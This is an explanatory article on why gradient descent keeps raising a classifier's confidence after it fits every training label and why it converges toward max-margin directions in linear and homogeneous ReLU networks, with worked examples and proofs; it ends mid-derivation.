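# Why gradient descent keeps making ReLU networks more confident after they fit every training label, and which solution it reaches

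## Why does training go on once every label is predicted correctly?

A neural-network classifier is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into a score for each possible label. Training changes the weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores match the labels of a set of training examples. With the losses normally used for classification, the weights keep growing even after the network labels every training example correctly. The probabilities that the network assigns to its answers keep rising towards 100%, and the boundary between the classes can keep shifting. Most of the explanation is elementary and can be seen in a very small network.

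### The network and its loss

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons computes

f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + a₂ max(0, w₂·x) + … + aₘ max(0, wₘ·x).

Here x is the list of input features, each w is a list of weights of the same length, w·x is their inner product, and each a is a single output weight. A neuron contributes nothing on one side of a flat boundary and a linearly growing amount on the other, so the sum of neurons can separate classes that no straight line can. The vector θ contains all the weights of both layers. The two classes are +1 and −1, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted label.

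Networks in practice are usually overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit all the training labels in many different ways. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, give the example of Wide ResNet, an image classifier with about 100 times as many parameters as training examples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the labels of standard image datasets with random ones, and the networks still fitted every training label with no change to the training settings. On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of image, their error on new images was then 90%, the same as guessing. The paper also shows by construction that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n points in d dimensions.

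Yet when trained on the true labels, the same networks fit the training data and also do well on new images, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats as needing an explanation. An interpolating solution, here, is any setting of the weights that predicts every training label correctly. Many exist, some useful and some worthless on new data, and fitting the training labels does not by itself determine which one training reaches. One could add a term to the loss that penalises large weights, but Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, notes that networks seem to generalise well without it. Researchers therefore suspect that the training algorithm has an implicit bias, meaning that it tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, even when no term in the loss favours them.

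The raw output f(x) is a logit. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability for the label +1, so a logit of 0 means 50%. Confidence is the probability the network gives to the label it predicts, whether or not that label is right. The margin of an example with true label y is q = y·f(x), which is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. The margin of a dataset is the smallest margin among its examples. The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−q)), which equals minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label. The training loss ℒ(θ) is the sum of this loss over the training examples.

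With more than two classes, the network has one logit per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is again minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, and the margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit.

An example with a margin of zero or less has a logistic loss of at least ln 2, about 0.693. So if the total loss is below ln 2, every example has a positive margin and every label is predicted correctly. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, use this threshold to mark the start of the late phase of training, and they warn that a training accuracy of 100% does not mean a training loss of zero.

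Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating the update θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℒ(θₜ), where the gradient ∇ℒ points in the direction of steepest increase and η is the learning rate, a constant in the simplest case. (ReLU has no derivative at zero, so software uses a chosen value there, commonly 0.) Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which θ follows dθ/dt = −∇ℒ(θ). Theorists often work with gradient flow because it is easier to analyse.

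### What doubling the weights does

Suppose a network has one hidden neuron, both its weights are 1, and its only training example is x = 1 with label +1. The logit is 1 · max(0, 1 · 1) = 1, so the prediction is correct, with a confidence of σ(1), or 73%, and a loss of 0.313. If both weights double, the hidden neuron outputs 2 and the output weight doubles that to give a logit of 4. Confidence rises to 98.2% and the loss drops to 0.018. The logit at every input is four times what it was, so no predicted label changes.

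| Weights multiplied by | Logit | Confidence | Loss if the label is right | Loss if the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 4.018 |
| 3 | 9 | 99.988% | 0.00012 | 9.000 |
| 4 | 16 | 99.99999% | 0.0000001 | 16.000 |

The last column shows why perfect accuracy is a turning point. *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) splits the logits exactly into a direction and a scale, and shows that larger logits lower the loss on correct examples but raise it on misclassified ones. With one right and one wrong example of the same logit size, doubling the weights raises the total loss from 1.63 to 4.04. Scaling up the weights can therefore increase the total loss while mistakes remain, but decreases it once every label is predicted correctly.

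Suppose every margin q is positive, so the network predicts every training label correctly. Multiplying all the logits by some c > 1 multiplies every margin by c, which lowers every term log(1 + e^(−q)) of the loss. A solution that fits every label therefore cannot be a minimum. The loss tends to zero as c grows, but no finite weights bring it to zero, because log(1 + e^(−q)) is positive for every finite q. Schechtman and Schreuder (2025) start from this observation in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*.

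A theorem in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) covers multiple classes. The cross-entropy loss on an example equals log(1 + Σ e^(−gap)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes and each gap is the true class's logit minus the wrong one's. With perfect accuracy, all the gaps are positive, so scaling up the logits widens them all, which lowers the loss.

### Which networks scale in this way

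The factor of four came from two layers that each contributed a factor of two. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L. An L-layer ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input or to the output) has this property because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z), so the factor passes through each layer.

A network can have bias terms in its first hidden layer and still be homogeneous, as Vardi notes. In a·max(0, w·x + b), doubling a, w and b still multiplies the result by four. An output bias added to this expression would only double, so the sum would no longer scale by a single factor. In *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026) study a small network with an output bias, max(0, wx + b) + max(0, −wx + b) + g. Its output weights are fixed at 1, so doubling w, b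 and g doubles the output, and the network is homogeneous of order 1. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it back later, generally break homogeneity.

But the absence of a finite minimum does not depend on homogeneity. In most networks the last layer is a linear function of its own weights and biases, so scaling that layer alone multiplies all the logits by the same factor, and the same argument applies. Homogeneity gives a simple relation between the logits and the length of the whole weight vector, and the theory of ReLU networks relies on it heavily.

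### Why gradient descent goes that way

For homogeneous networks, Euler's identity shows that gradient descent moves outwards, which the existence of a lower loss further out does not prove by itself. By this identity, each example's margin q satisfies ∇q·θ = L·q. In the one-neuron network above, q is the product of the two weights. At θ = (1, 1), its gradient is (1, 1), and the inner product of the gradient with θ is 2, which is L times the logit.

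Lyu and Li use this identity to follow the length of the weight vector, written ‖θ‖. Let s be the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label on an example. The slope of the logistic loss in q is −s, so the downhill direction −∇ℒ is the sum of s∇q over the examples, and its inner product with θ is L times the sum of s·q. When all labels are right, every term of that sum is positive. The gradient therefore cannot be zero at an interpolating solution. Squaring the update rule gives something more:

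‖θₜ₊₁‖² = ‖θₜ‖² + 2ηL Σ s·q + η²‖∇ℒ‖².

Both added terms are positive, so any gradient step from an interpolating solution lengthens the weight vector, whatever the learning rate. This does not prove that the length grows without bound, and it does not rule out that a large step could make the network misclassify some training examples again.

Each step also adds less confidence as the network becomes more confident. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step in the one-neuron example raises a logit of 1 to 1.055, but a logit of 4 only to 4.014, because s has fallen from 27% to 1.8%.

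Measurements on larger networks agree with the theory. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) used the cross-entropy loss to train ReLU networks with two hidden layers, and a small transformer (the architecture behind language models), on arithmetic modulo 113. After training accuracy reached 100%, the updates aligned with the direction that only scales the logits. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, rose to as much as 0.9. Networks with bias terms behaved much like those without, though the theory gives no guarantee for them. Prieto and colleagues also found that computers depart from the mathematics once the correct logit is far enough ahead, because rounding then makes the computed loss exactly zero.

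### The squared loss has somewhere to stop

Training would not keep making the network more confident if the loss had a target value for the output, as the squared loss (f(x) − y)² does. With label 1 and logit 1, the squared loss is zero, and doubling the weights of the one-neuron network raises the output to 4 and the loss to 9. Each example's gradient contains the factor f(x) − y, so once the network matches every target exactly, the gradient is zero and training ends at finite weights.

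Du and colleagues proved that this endpoint is within reach for two-layer ReLU networks. If the hidden layer is wide enough and no two inputs are parallel, gradient descent from a random start drives the squared loss to zero at a geometric rate, and every neuron's weights stay close to where they began. (The width in the proof is enormous, growing with the sixth power of the number of examples.)

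The squared loss doesn't determine which solution training reaches either, since an overparameterised network can fit all the targets exactly in many ways. Researchers have long known that gradient descent on a linear model, started from the origin, reaches the exact fit with the smallest weight norm. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* that, on high-dimensional random data, ReLU models of one or two neurons get close to the minimum-norm solution but don't reach it exactly. For n examples with d independent features of equal variance, the distance to that solution shrinks like √(n/d).

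That rule cannot apply unchanged to the logistic loss, because the norm keeps growing instead of settling. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied the direction of a linear classifier's weight vector, since the vector itself does not converge.

### Size and direction

Any nonzero weight vector is the product of its length ‖θ‖ and its direction θ/‖θ‖. In a homogeneous network, the predicted labels depend only on the direction, while the length scales the logits. Dividing the dataset's margin by ‖θ‖^L gives the normalised margin, which also depends only on the direction. In the one-neuron example, ‖θ‖² is 2 and the normalised margin is 1/2. Doubling the weights raises ‖θ‖² to 8, the margin to 4 and the confidence from 73% to 98.2%, but the normalised margin is still 1/2.

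The normalised margin can also differ while the confidence stays the same. An output weight of 2 and a hidden weight of 0.5 give the same output as two weights of 1 at every input, so the logit is still 1, but ‖θ‖² is 4.25 and the normalised margin is only 0.24. Two equal weights with the same ‖θ‖² would give a logit of 2.125 and a confidence of 89%. Raw confidence can therefore rise because the weight vector gets longer or because it turns in a better direction, and we can't tell which from the confidence alone.

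In real training, the network's prediction surface usually both scales up and changes shape. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden neurons and squared ReLU activations on simple synthetic data. Its prediction surface kept changing well after the network first classified every training example correctly, in a way that scaling alone could not have caused.

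The direction of θ also matters more as ‖θ‖ grows. Compare two directions of a two-layer network on a single example, with normalised margins of 0.5 and 0.4. At ‖θ‖² = 2 their losses are 0.313 and 0.371. At ‖θ‖² = 32 both losses are tiny, but the second is about 25 times the first. The remaining questions about a network that has fitted its data are therefore how fast ‖θ‖ grows and where θ/‖θ‖ goes. Soudry and colleagues answered both for linear classifiers and found that θ/‖θ‖ approaches the direction with the largest margin.

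## Which solution does gradient descent approach in a linear classifier?

A linear classifier computes f(x) = w·x, with one weight per feature, so it is homogeneous of order 1. To simplify the notation, we flip the sign of every input whose label is −1 and define the signed point z = y·x, so that each example's margin is w·z. The data are linearly separable if some w gives every signed point a positive margin. Such a w exists when the input vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as examples, because the model can then match any list of logits exactly.

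For such a w, the normalised margin is the smallest w·z divided by ‖w‖, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. If we scale each separating w so that its smallest w·z is 1, its normalised margin is 1/‖w‖, so the shortest scaled vector gives the direction with the largest normalised margin. We can therefore find this direction by solving the max-margin problem: minimise ‖w‖² subject to w·z ≥ 1 for every example. Its only solution, ŵ, is also the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, an older method that imposes these constraints explicitly.

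### The theorem and its rates

Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss reaches the same direction without any constraint. On separable data the weights follow

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t counts the steps and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The first term grows without limit, so w/‖w‖ approaches ŵ/‖ŵ‖. The starting point does not affect the limit, and neither does the learning rate, provided it is constant and below 8/σ², where σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix. (Much larger constant rates also work on separable data, as *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) shows.)

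After t steps, the loss falls like 1/t and ‖w‖ grows like log t. The distance between w/‖w‖ and ŵ/‖ŵ‖ shrinks only like 1/log t, and so does the gap between the current normalised margin and the best one. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps. Halving the distance reached after a thousand steps takes about a million steps in total, and reducing it to a quarter takes about 10¹².

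The result extends to several classes with the cross-entropy loss. Each class then has its own weight vector, and the limit minimises the sum of their squared lengths, subject to the true class's logit exceeding every other logit by at least 1 on every training example. A bias term b changes the solution slightly because it acts as one more weight, applied to a constant feature added to every input. Gradient descent therefore approaches the minimum of ‖w‖² + b², whereas the usual support vector machine minimises only ‖w‖².

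### Why the nearest examples dominate the gradient

For large margins, the logistic loss is almost exactly e^(−q). The downhill direction is therefore close to the sum of e^(−w·z) z over the examples, so each example pulls w towards its own signed point z with strength e^(−w·z). Suppose one example has a margin of 1 per unit length of w and another has 1.5. The farther example pulls 37% as strongly as the nearer one when ‖w‖ is 2, but only 0.005% as strongly when ‖w‖ is 20.

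As the weights grow, nearly all of each update comes from the examples closest to the boundary. The accumulated updates eventually become much larger than the initial weights, so if the direction of w converges, its limit is a combination of the nearest signed points with non-negative coefficients. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions then imply that this limit is the direction of ŵ.

The KKT conditions are first-order conditions for an optimum under constraints. For the max-margin problem they require a coefficient α ≥ 0 for each example such that:

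- ŵ is the sum of αz over the examples;
- every margin ŵ·z is at least 1;
- α is zero for every example whose margin is more than 1.

The examples with a margin of exactly 1 are the support vectors, and ŵ is a combination of them alone.

A KKT point must be an optimum here because the objective is convex and the constraints are linear, though it need not be one in a non-convex problem. If v is any other vector whose margins are all at least 1, then v·ŵ = Σ α v·z ≥ Σ α. Since α is nonzero only where ŵ·z = 1, Σ α = Σ α ŵ·z = ‖ŵ‖². So ‖ŵ‖² ≤ v·ŵ ≤ ‖v‖‖ŵ‖, which means v is at least as long as ŵ. The first step requires the margin to be linear in the weights, which it isn't for a ReLU network with more than one trained layer.

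The logarithm arises because the gradient shrinks as w grows. If w = gŵ, the gradient weights each support vector by e^(−g), so g grows at a rate proportional to e^(−g). Solving this equation gives g as log t plus a constant.

So far we have assumed that the direction has a limit. Soudry and colleagues give a short proof without that assumption for gradient flow on the exponential loss e^(−q). They choose a fixed vector w̃ with e^(−w̃·z) = α at every support vector, and track the remainder r = w − ŵ log t − w̃. With a = z·r, each support vector contributes (α/t)(e^(−a) − 1)a to the rate of change of ½‖r‖². This contribution is never positive, because e^(−a) − 1 and a have opposite signs. The other examples have margins of at least some θ > 1 under ŵ, and together they contribute at most a constant times t^(−θ). The integral of t^(−θ) out to infinity is finite, so r stays bounded.

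The proof also shows that the exceptional datasets are those in which some support vector has α = 0. No w̃ exists for these datasets, because an exponential cannot be zero. The remainder can then grow like log log t, which is still too slow to change the limiting direction.

### A two-point example

Take gradient flow on the exponential loss, starting from w = 0, with the signed points (1, 0) and (0, 2). The loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂), so the two weights evolve independently:

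dw₁/dt = e^(−w₁), which gives w₁ = log(t + 1);

dw₂/dt = 2e^(−2w₂), which gives w₂ = ½ log(4t + 1).

The max-margin problem requires w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest vector that satisfies both constraints is ŵ = (1, 0.5). Both points are support vectors, with coefficients 1 and 0.25. The target ratio w₂/w₁ is 0.5, and the largest possible normalised margin is 0.894.

| t | w₁ | w₂ | w₂/w₁ | Loss | Confidence on (1, 0) | Normalised margin |
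|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.805 | 1.161 | 0.7 | 66.7% | 0.653 |
| 10³ | 6.909 | 4.147 | 0.600 | 0.00125 | 99.9% | 0.857 |
| 10⁶ | 13.816 | 7.601 | 0.550 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.9999% | 0.876 |
| 10¹² | 27.631 | 14.509 | 0.525 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 99.9999999999% | 0.885 |
| limit | ∞ | ∞ | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0.894 |

At t = 10³ the confidence is already 99.9%, but the normalised margin is still 4% below its maximum. For large t, w₂ is almost exactly ½ log t + log 2, so the remainder in the theorem is a fixed shift of log 2 in the second weight. The direction improves only because the growing weights make that shift relatively smaller. The ratio exceeds 0.5 by about log 2/log t, so it doesn't fall to 0.51 until t = 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

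A third signed point at (2, 2) would not change the limit. Its margin under ŵ is 3, so its contribution to the gradient falls like 1/t³, while those of the support vectors fall like 1/t. Its total contribution is finite and changes only the remainder.

### Which losses lead to the max-margin direction

The examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient because e^(−q) shrinks by a fixed factor whenever q grows by a fixed amount, however large q already is. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that, under some technical conditions, gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction when the slope of the loss eventually falls faster than every power of 1/q. With a heavier tail, such as a power law, it may approach some other direction.

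Suppose the loss in the two-point example is 1/q for large q, so that each example pulls with strength 1/q². Then w₁³ grows like 3t and w₂³ like 1.5t, so the ratio w₂/w₁ tends to 0.794 instead of 0.5, and the normalised margin tends to 0.783 instead of 0.894. The farther examples never become negligible, because doubling all the margins divides every pull by four and leaves their relative strengths unchanged.

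The shortfall can be much worse with many examples. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) constructs datasets of n examples for the loss q^(−b). The best normalised margin on these datasets does not depend on n, but the limiting direction has a margin of order n^(−1/(b+1)), which is 1/√n when b = 1.

The main theorem of Ji and colleagues gives another way to see how the loss's tail affects the direction of gradient descent. For each length B, consider the vector with the lowest loss among those no longer than B. They proved that if either gradient descent or these vectors, as B grows, approach a limiting direction, then both approach the same one, provided the learning rate is small enough. With an exponential tail and a large B, the example with the smallest margin accounts for most of the loss, so the best vector of a given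 length is close to the one with the largest normalised margin. With a power-law tail, the other examples still affect which vector is best. They also built a convex, decreasing loss that alternates between e^(−q) and 1/q infinitely often, and for this loss the direction never settles.

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − q), is exactly zero once every margin q reaches 1, so gradient descent typically stops at finite weights that depend on where it started.

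Nacson and colleagues found that, with a fixed learning rate, no tail in the family they studied makes gradient descent approach ŵ faster than the exponential tail, whose rate is 1/log t. If the slope of the loss falls like e^(−q²), for example, the gradients vanish sooner, the weights grow only like √(log t), and the guaranteed rate for the margin drops to 1/√(log t). They said they had no intuitive explanation for why the exponential tail is best.

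### Step sizes that grow as the loss falls

Gradient descent approaches ŵ slowly because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Dividing each step by the loss counteracts this. For gradient flow, the division changes only the speed along the path. In the two-point example, the rescaled flow takes 35 units of time to reach the position that ordinary gradient flow reaches at t = 10¹². It reaches the ratio of 0.51 in 87 units, compared with 10³⁰ for ordinary gradient flow.

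With discrete steps one also has to make sure that the larger steps don't overshoot. Nacson and colleagues divided the gradient by the exponential loss and multiplied by 1/√(t + 1), which brought the margin gap down to order log t/√t. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, then removed the extra factor of 1/√(t + 1). Their analysis follows the share of the gradient that comes from each example, alongside the weights themselves. For the exponential loss and almost all separable data, they bounded the error in direction by a constant times

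log n / (η₀ℒ₀ + η₁ℒ₁ + … + ηₜ₋₁ℒₜ₋₁),

where ηⱼ is the learning rate at step j and ℒⱼ is the average training loss at that step. With a constant learning rate, ℒⱼ falls like 1/j, so the sum grows like log t. With ηⱼ = 1/ℒⱼ every term is 1 and the sum is t. The same bound therefore gives log n/log t for constant steps and log n/t for growing ones.

Ji and Telgarsky also proved that neither rate can be improved in general, using a dataset that has, up to a reflection, one signed point at (0.1, 0) and n − 1 copies of (0.2, 0.2). The max-margin direction is (1, 0), and the point at (0.1, 0) is the only support vector. Early in training, the copies raise w₂ to at least log(n/2). It never decreases afterward, because the support vector has no second component, so the direction gets closer to (1, 0) only as w₁ outgrows w₂. For n = 1,000, w₂ is at least 6.2, and with constant steps w₁ grows only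 logarithmically.

The step size 1/ℒ grows exponentially during training. Ji and Telgarsky note that people rarely use such steps in practice and that it is unclear whether the result carries over to deep networks. There is a little evidence that normalised steps help outside the linear case. Nacson and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 5,000 hidden neurons for 3,000 steps on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its test error was 1.4% with normalised steps and 1.91% with ordinary ones. But the normalised steps also reached a much lower training loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin.

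More recent work has improved some of these speeds. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) lists a margin gap of order log t/t² for accelerated methods, which use information from earlier steps. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (Kale, Marion and colleagues, 2026) proves that the logistic loss falls almost exponentially, without ever rising, when the step sizes follow an increasing schedule fixed in advance. The theorem gives no convergence rate for the direction, and the schedule depends on the best normalised margin of the data, which is usually unknown before training.

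The choice of optimiser can affect which solution training approaches, as well as how fast. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's gradient size plus a small constant. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Adam approaches the same direction as gradient descent when that constant is held fixed. Without the constant, Adam maximises the margin relative to the size of the largest single weight instead of the length ‖w‖.

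### The early phase

All the rates above describe large t, but the direction of w often gets much closer to that of ŵ before they apply. In the two-point example, the cosine of the angle between w and ŵ rises from 0.8 at the start to 0.98 by t = 10 and 0.997 at t = 10³. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, analysed this early phase for gradient flow and small constant steps, with both the exponential and logistic losses.

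Suppose the inputs have length at most 1 and the best normalised margin is γ. If w starts pointing away from ŵ, it first turns until the cosine of the angle between them is no longer negative. The cosine then rises to about γ, or to about √γ on favourable data, where the average of the signed points has a normalised margin close to 1. Bao proved upper and lower bounds under which 1 minus the cosine falls like log log t during this stage. This alignment is weak, since with γ = 0.2 even a cosine of √γ means an angle of 63°.

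The bounds describe the shape of the early curve much better than its speed. Bao gives the time needed to bring 1 minus the cosine down to δ as O(exp(exp(−δ))). Since exp(exp(−δ)) is never more than e, the size of the bound depends on the constants, which the explicit formula in the proof places inside the exponents. For γ = 0.2, an average signed point with normalised margin 0.6, and a start at right angles to ŵ, the formula guarantees a cosine of 0.2 only after a time longer than exp(10²⁰⁰).

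In Bao's simulations, the same thing took a few dozen steps. On two-dimensional datasets of 50 points with γ between 0.1 and 0.5, the cosine passed γ after 17 to 36 steps and √γ after 20 to 39, and reached 0.999 after 115 to 195. The weights started close to zero and the learning rate was about 0.001, so after 195 steps they had moved by at most about 0.2. No logit could be much larger than that, so the confidence on every example was still below 60%.

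When the weights are this small, all the examples contribute nearly equally to the gradient, and w moves in the direction of the average of the signed points. The fast alignment must therefore have come mostly from that average lying close to ŵ in these datasets, since the nearest examples did not yet dominate the gradient. On Ji and Telgarsky's dataset, with its n − 1 copies of (0.2, 0.2), the average is about 45° away from ŵ, so starting from zero gives an early cosine between w and ŵ of only about 0.7.

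### From one linear layer to several

Adding more linear layers, with no ReLU between them, changes little. The product of the layers is still a linear classifier, and Nacson and colleagues showed that it approaches the same max-margin direction if the loss tends to zero and both the classifier and its gradients converge in direction. For the exponential loss, and when the support vectors span the data, the gap between its margin and the maximum margin shrinks like 1/log t at any depth.

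Soudry and colleagues' theorem also applies directly to a ReLU network if gradient descent trains only one layer, the loss tends to zero, and after some step no hidden neuron switches on or off for any training example. From then on, the network's output on the training data is a linear function of the trained weights, so their direction approaches the max-margin direction for that layer. When several layers train at once, the output contains products of weights from different layers, and the max-margin problem is no longer convex.

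## What is proved about ReLU networks that have fitted their data?

A weaker result than the linear theorem holds when several layers of a ReLU network train together. Lyu and Li proved that once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow on a homogeneous network drives the loss to zero while the normalised margin rises overall. The direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions of the max-margin problem, but these points need not be optimal.

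### The assumptions

The theorem needs four things:

- The network is homogeneous of order L.
- Its output is a reasonably regular function of the weights: it has no infinitely steep parts, and the chain rule holds along the path of training. ReLU networks qualify.
- The loss has an exponential tail. The exponential loss e^(−q), the logistic loss and the cross-entropy loss all do.
- At some time t₀ the training loss is below a threshold, which is 1 for the exponential loss and ln 2 for the logistic loss.

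There is no condition on the network's width, the data distribution or the starting weights. A loss below the threshold at t₀ means that the network classifies every training example correctly, and it continues to do so because gradient flow never raises the loss.

ReLU networks have no gradient at the points where a neuron switches on or off. At these points, Lyu and Li use the Clarke subdifferential, the set of all weighted averages of the limits approached by nearby gradients, and let gradient flow follow any member of that set. For gradient descent with discrete steps, their proof assumes the network is twice continuously differentiable, which rules out ReLU networks.

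### The smoothed margin

The normalised margin itself can fall for a while. This can happen on the linear dataset that Ji and Telgarsky used to show that the rates for linear classifiers are tight. The dataset has one signed point at (0.1, 0) and 999 copies of (0.2, 0.2). Suppose gradient flow on the exponential loss starts in the max-margin direction, at w = (40, 0), where the loss is 0.35 and the normalised margin is 0.1. The copies account for 95% of the loss, so they pull w away from that direction. When w₂ reaches 10, w₁ is 51.9 and the normalised margin has dropped to 0.098. It recovers later because w₂ never passes 15.7 while w₁ grows without limit.

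Lyu and Li therefore follow a smoothed margin, which for the exponential loss is

γ̃(θ) = log(1/ℒ(θ)) / ‖θ‖^L.

In the example it rises from 0.026 to 0.088 over the same stretch. To compare it with the normalised margin, let q_min be the smallest margin among N examples. The loss is at least e^(−q_min), the contribution of that one example, and at most N times as much. Taking logarithms and dividing by ‖θ‖^L gives

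normalised margin − log N/‖θ‖^L ≤ γ̃ ≤ normalised margin.

The gap between γ̃ and the normalised margin shrinks to zero as the weights grow. If γ̃ never falls, the normalised margin can never drop more than log N/‖θ(t)‖^L below its value at time t.

As a fraction of the normalised margin, though, the gap can be as large as log N/q_min, which shrinks slowly. With 60,000 examples log N is 11, so the bound guarantees agreement to within 10% only when the smallest margin reaches 110. The confidence on every training example is then within about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ of 100%. The gap is largest when all the examples have the same margin, and smaller when only a few are close to the minimum.

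For the logistic loss, log(1/(e^ℒ − 1)) replaces log(1/ℒ). Each expression is positive exactly when the loss is below its threshold, which is where the thresholds come from. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) uses a soft margin with an error of the same size to extend the analysis to Adam and Muon, for networks without kinks.

### Why the smoothed margin never falls

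The proof follows two quantities, the length of the weight vector and the loss, and compares how fast they change. Take the exponential loss and write ρ for ‖θ‖. The velocity of the weights under gradient flow is

dθ/dt = Σ e^(−q) ∇q,

where the sum runs over the examples. This velocity has a radial part, which points along θ and changes only its length, and a tangential part u, which is at right angles to θ and changes only its direction.

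Euler's identity, ∇q·θ = L·q, gives the radial speed. The inner product of the velocity with θ is L times ν = Σ e^(−q) q, so the radial speed is Lν/ρ and log ρ grows at the rate Lν/ρ². Every margin is at least q_min, which in turn is at least log(1/ℒ), so

ν ≥ ℒ log(1/ℒ).

The right-hand side is positive because ℒ < 1, so the weights are always getting longer.

Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the square of its speed. The two parts of the velocity are perpendicular, so their squares add:

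−dℒ/dt = (Lν/ρ)² + ‖u‖².

The logarithm of the smoothed margin is log log(1/ℒ) − L log ρ, and its rate of change is

(−dℒ/dt) / (ℒ log(1/ℒ)) − L²ν/ρ².

Replacing ℒ log(1/ℒ) with ν, which is at least as large, can only make the first term smaller. The rate of change is therefore at least

(1/ν)·[(Lν/ρ)² + ‖u‖²] − L²ν/ρ² = ‖u‖²/ν ≥ 0.

Radial motion lowers the loss by at least enough to offset the growth of ρ^L in the denominator of the smoothed margin. Any change in the direction of the weights then strictly increases the smoothed margin.

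The one-neuron network with input 1 and label +1 gives a check. With an output weight of 2 and a hidden weight of 0.5, the margin is 1 and the velocity is e^(−1)·(0.5, 2), or about (0.18, 0.74). The radial part of the velocity is 0.36 and the tangential part is 0.67, so the weight vector is mostly changing direction. The normalised margin, which equals the smoothed margin when there is only one example, is 0.24 and is rising at a relative rate of 1.2 per unit of time. If both weights are 1, the velocity is parallel to θ, so the normalised margin stays at 1/2.

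### How fast the loss falls and the weights grow

The same quantities give the rates. Since γ̃ never drops below its value at t₀, ρ^L is at most a constant times log(1/ℒ). The loss falls at least as fast as the radial part of the motion requires, and substituting the bounds on ν and ρ gives

−dℒ/dt ≥ c·ℒ²·(log(1/ℒ))^(2−2/L)

for some constant c > 0. Each ∇q is also at most a constant times ρ^(L−1) in length, which yields an upper bound of the same form. Integrating both bounds, Lyu and Li obtained

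ℒ(θ(t)) = Θ(1/(t(log t)^(2−2/L))) and ‖θ(t)‖ = Θ((log t)^(1/L)),

where Θ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors.

| Order L | Loss | Norm | Growth of the norm from t = 10³ to t = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/t | log t | 2 times |
| 2 | 1/(t log t) | (log t)^(1/2) | 1.41 times |
| 3 | 1/(t(log t)^(4/3)) | (log t)^(1/3) | 1.26 times |
| 50 | 1/(t(log t)^1.96) | (log t)^0.02 | 1.014 times |

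The last column treats the formula as exact, although it holds only up to constants. Depth strongly affects how fast the weights grow but hardly affects how fast the confidence grows, because the smallest margin is of order ‖θ‖^L and so grows like log t at every depth. In a deep network, a small increase in the norm is enough to double all the logits.

Nguyen and colleagues saw the difference between the first two orders when they trained a network with 16 hidden neurons to tell the digits 3 and 5 apart. The loss fell like 1/(t log t) when they trained both layers and like 1/t when they fixed the output weights. They used ordinary gradient descent on a plain ReLU network, a case that Lyu and Li's proof does not cover.

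### What the limiting direction satisfies

The max-margin problem for a network is to minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to q(θ) ≥ 1 for every example. As in the linear case, solving it gives the direction with the largest normalised margin. The KKT conditions require coefficients λ ≥ 0 such that

θ = Σ λ ∇q(θ),

with λ = 0 for every example whose margin is more than 1. They look like the conditions for a linear classifier, except that the gradients on the right now depend on θ. Every optimum satisfies them, but other points may too.

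Lyu and Li proved that if θ/‖θ‖ comes back arbitrarily close to some direction again and again, that direction is the direction of a KKT point. The argument uses log ρ as a clock instead of t. The bound ‖u‖²/ν then becomes

d log γ̃ / d log ρ ≥ L·‖dθ̂/d log ρ‖², where θ̂ = θ/‖θ‖.

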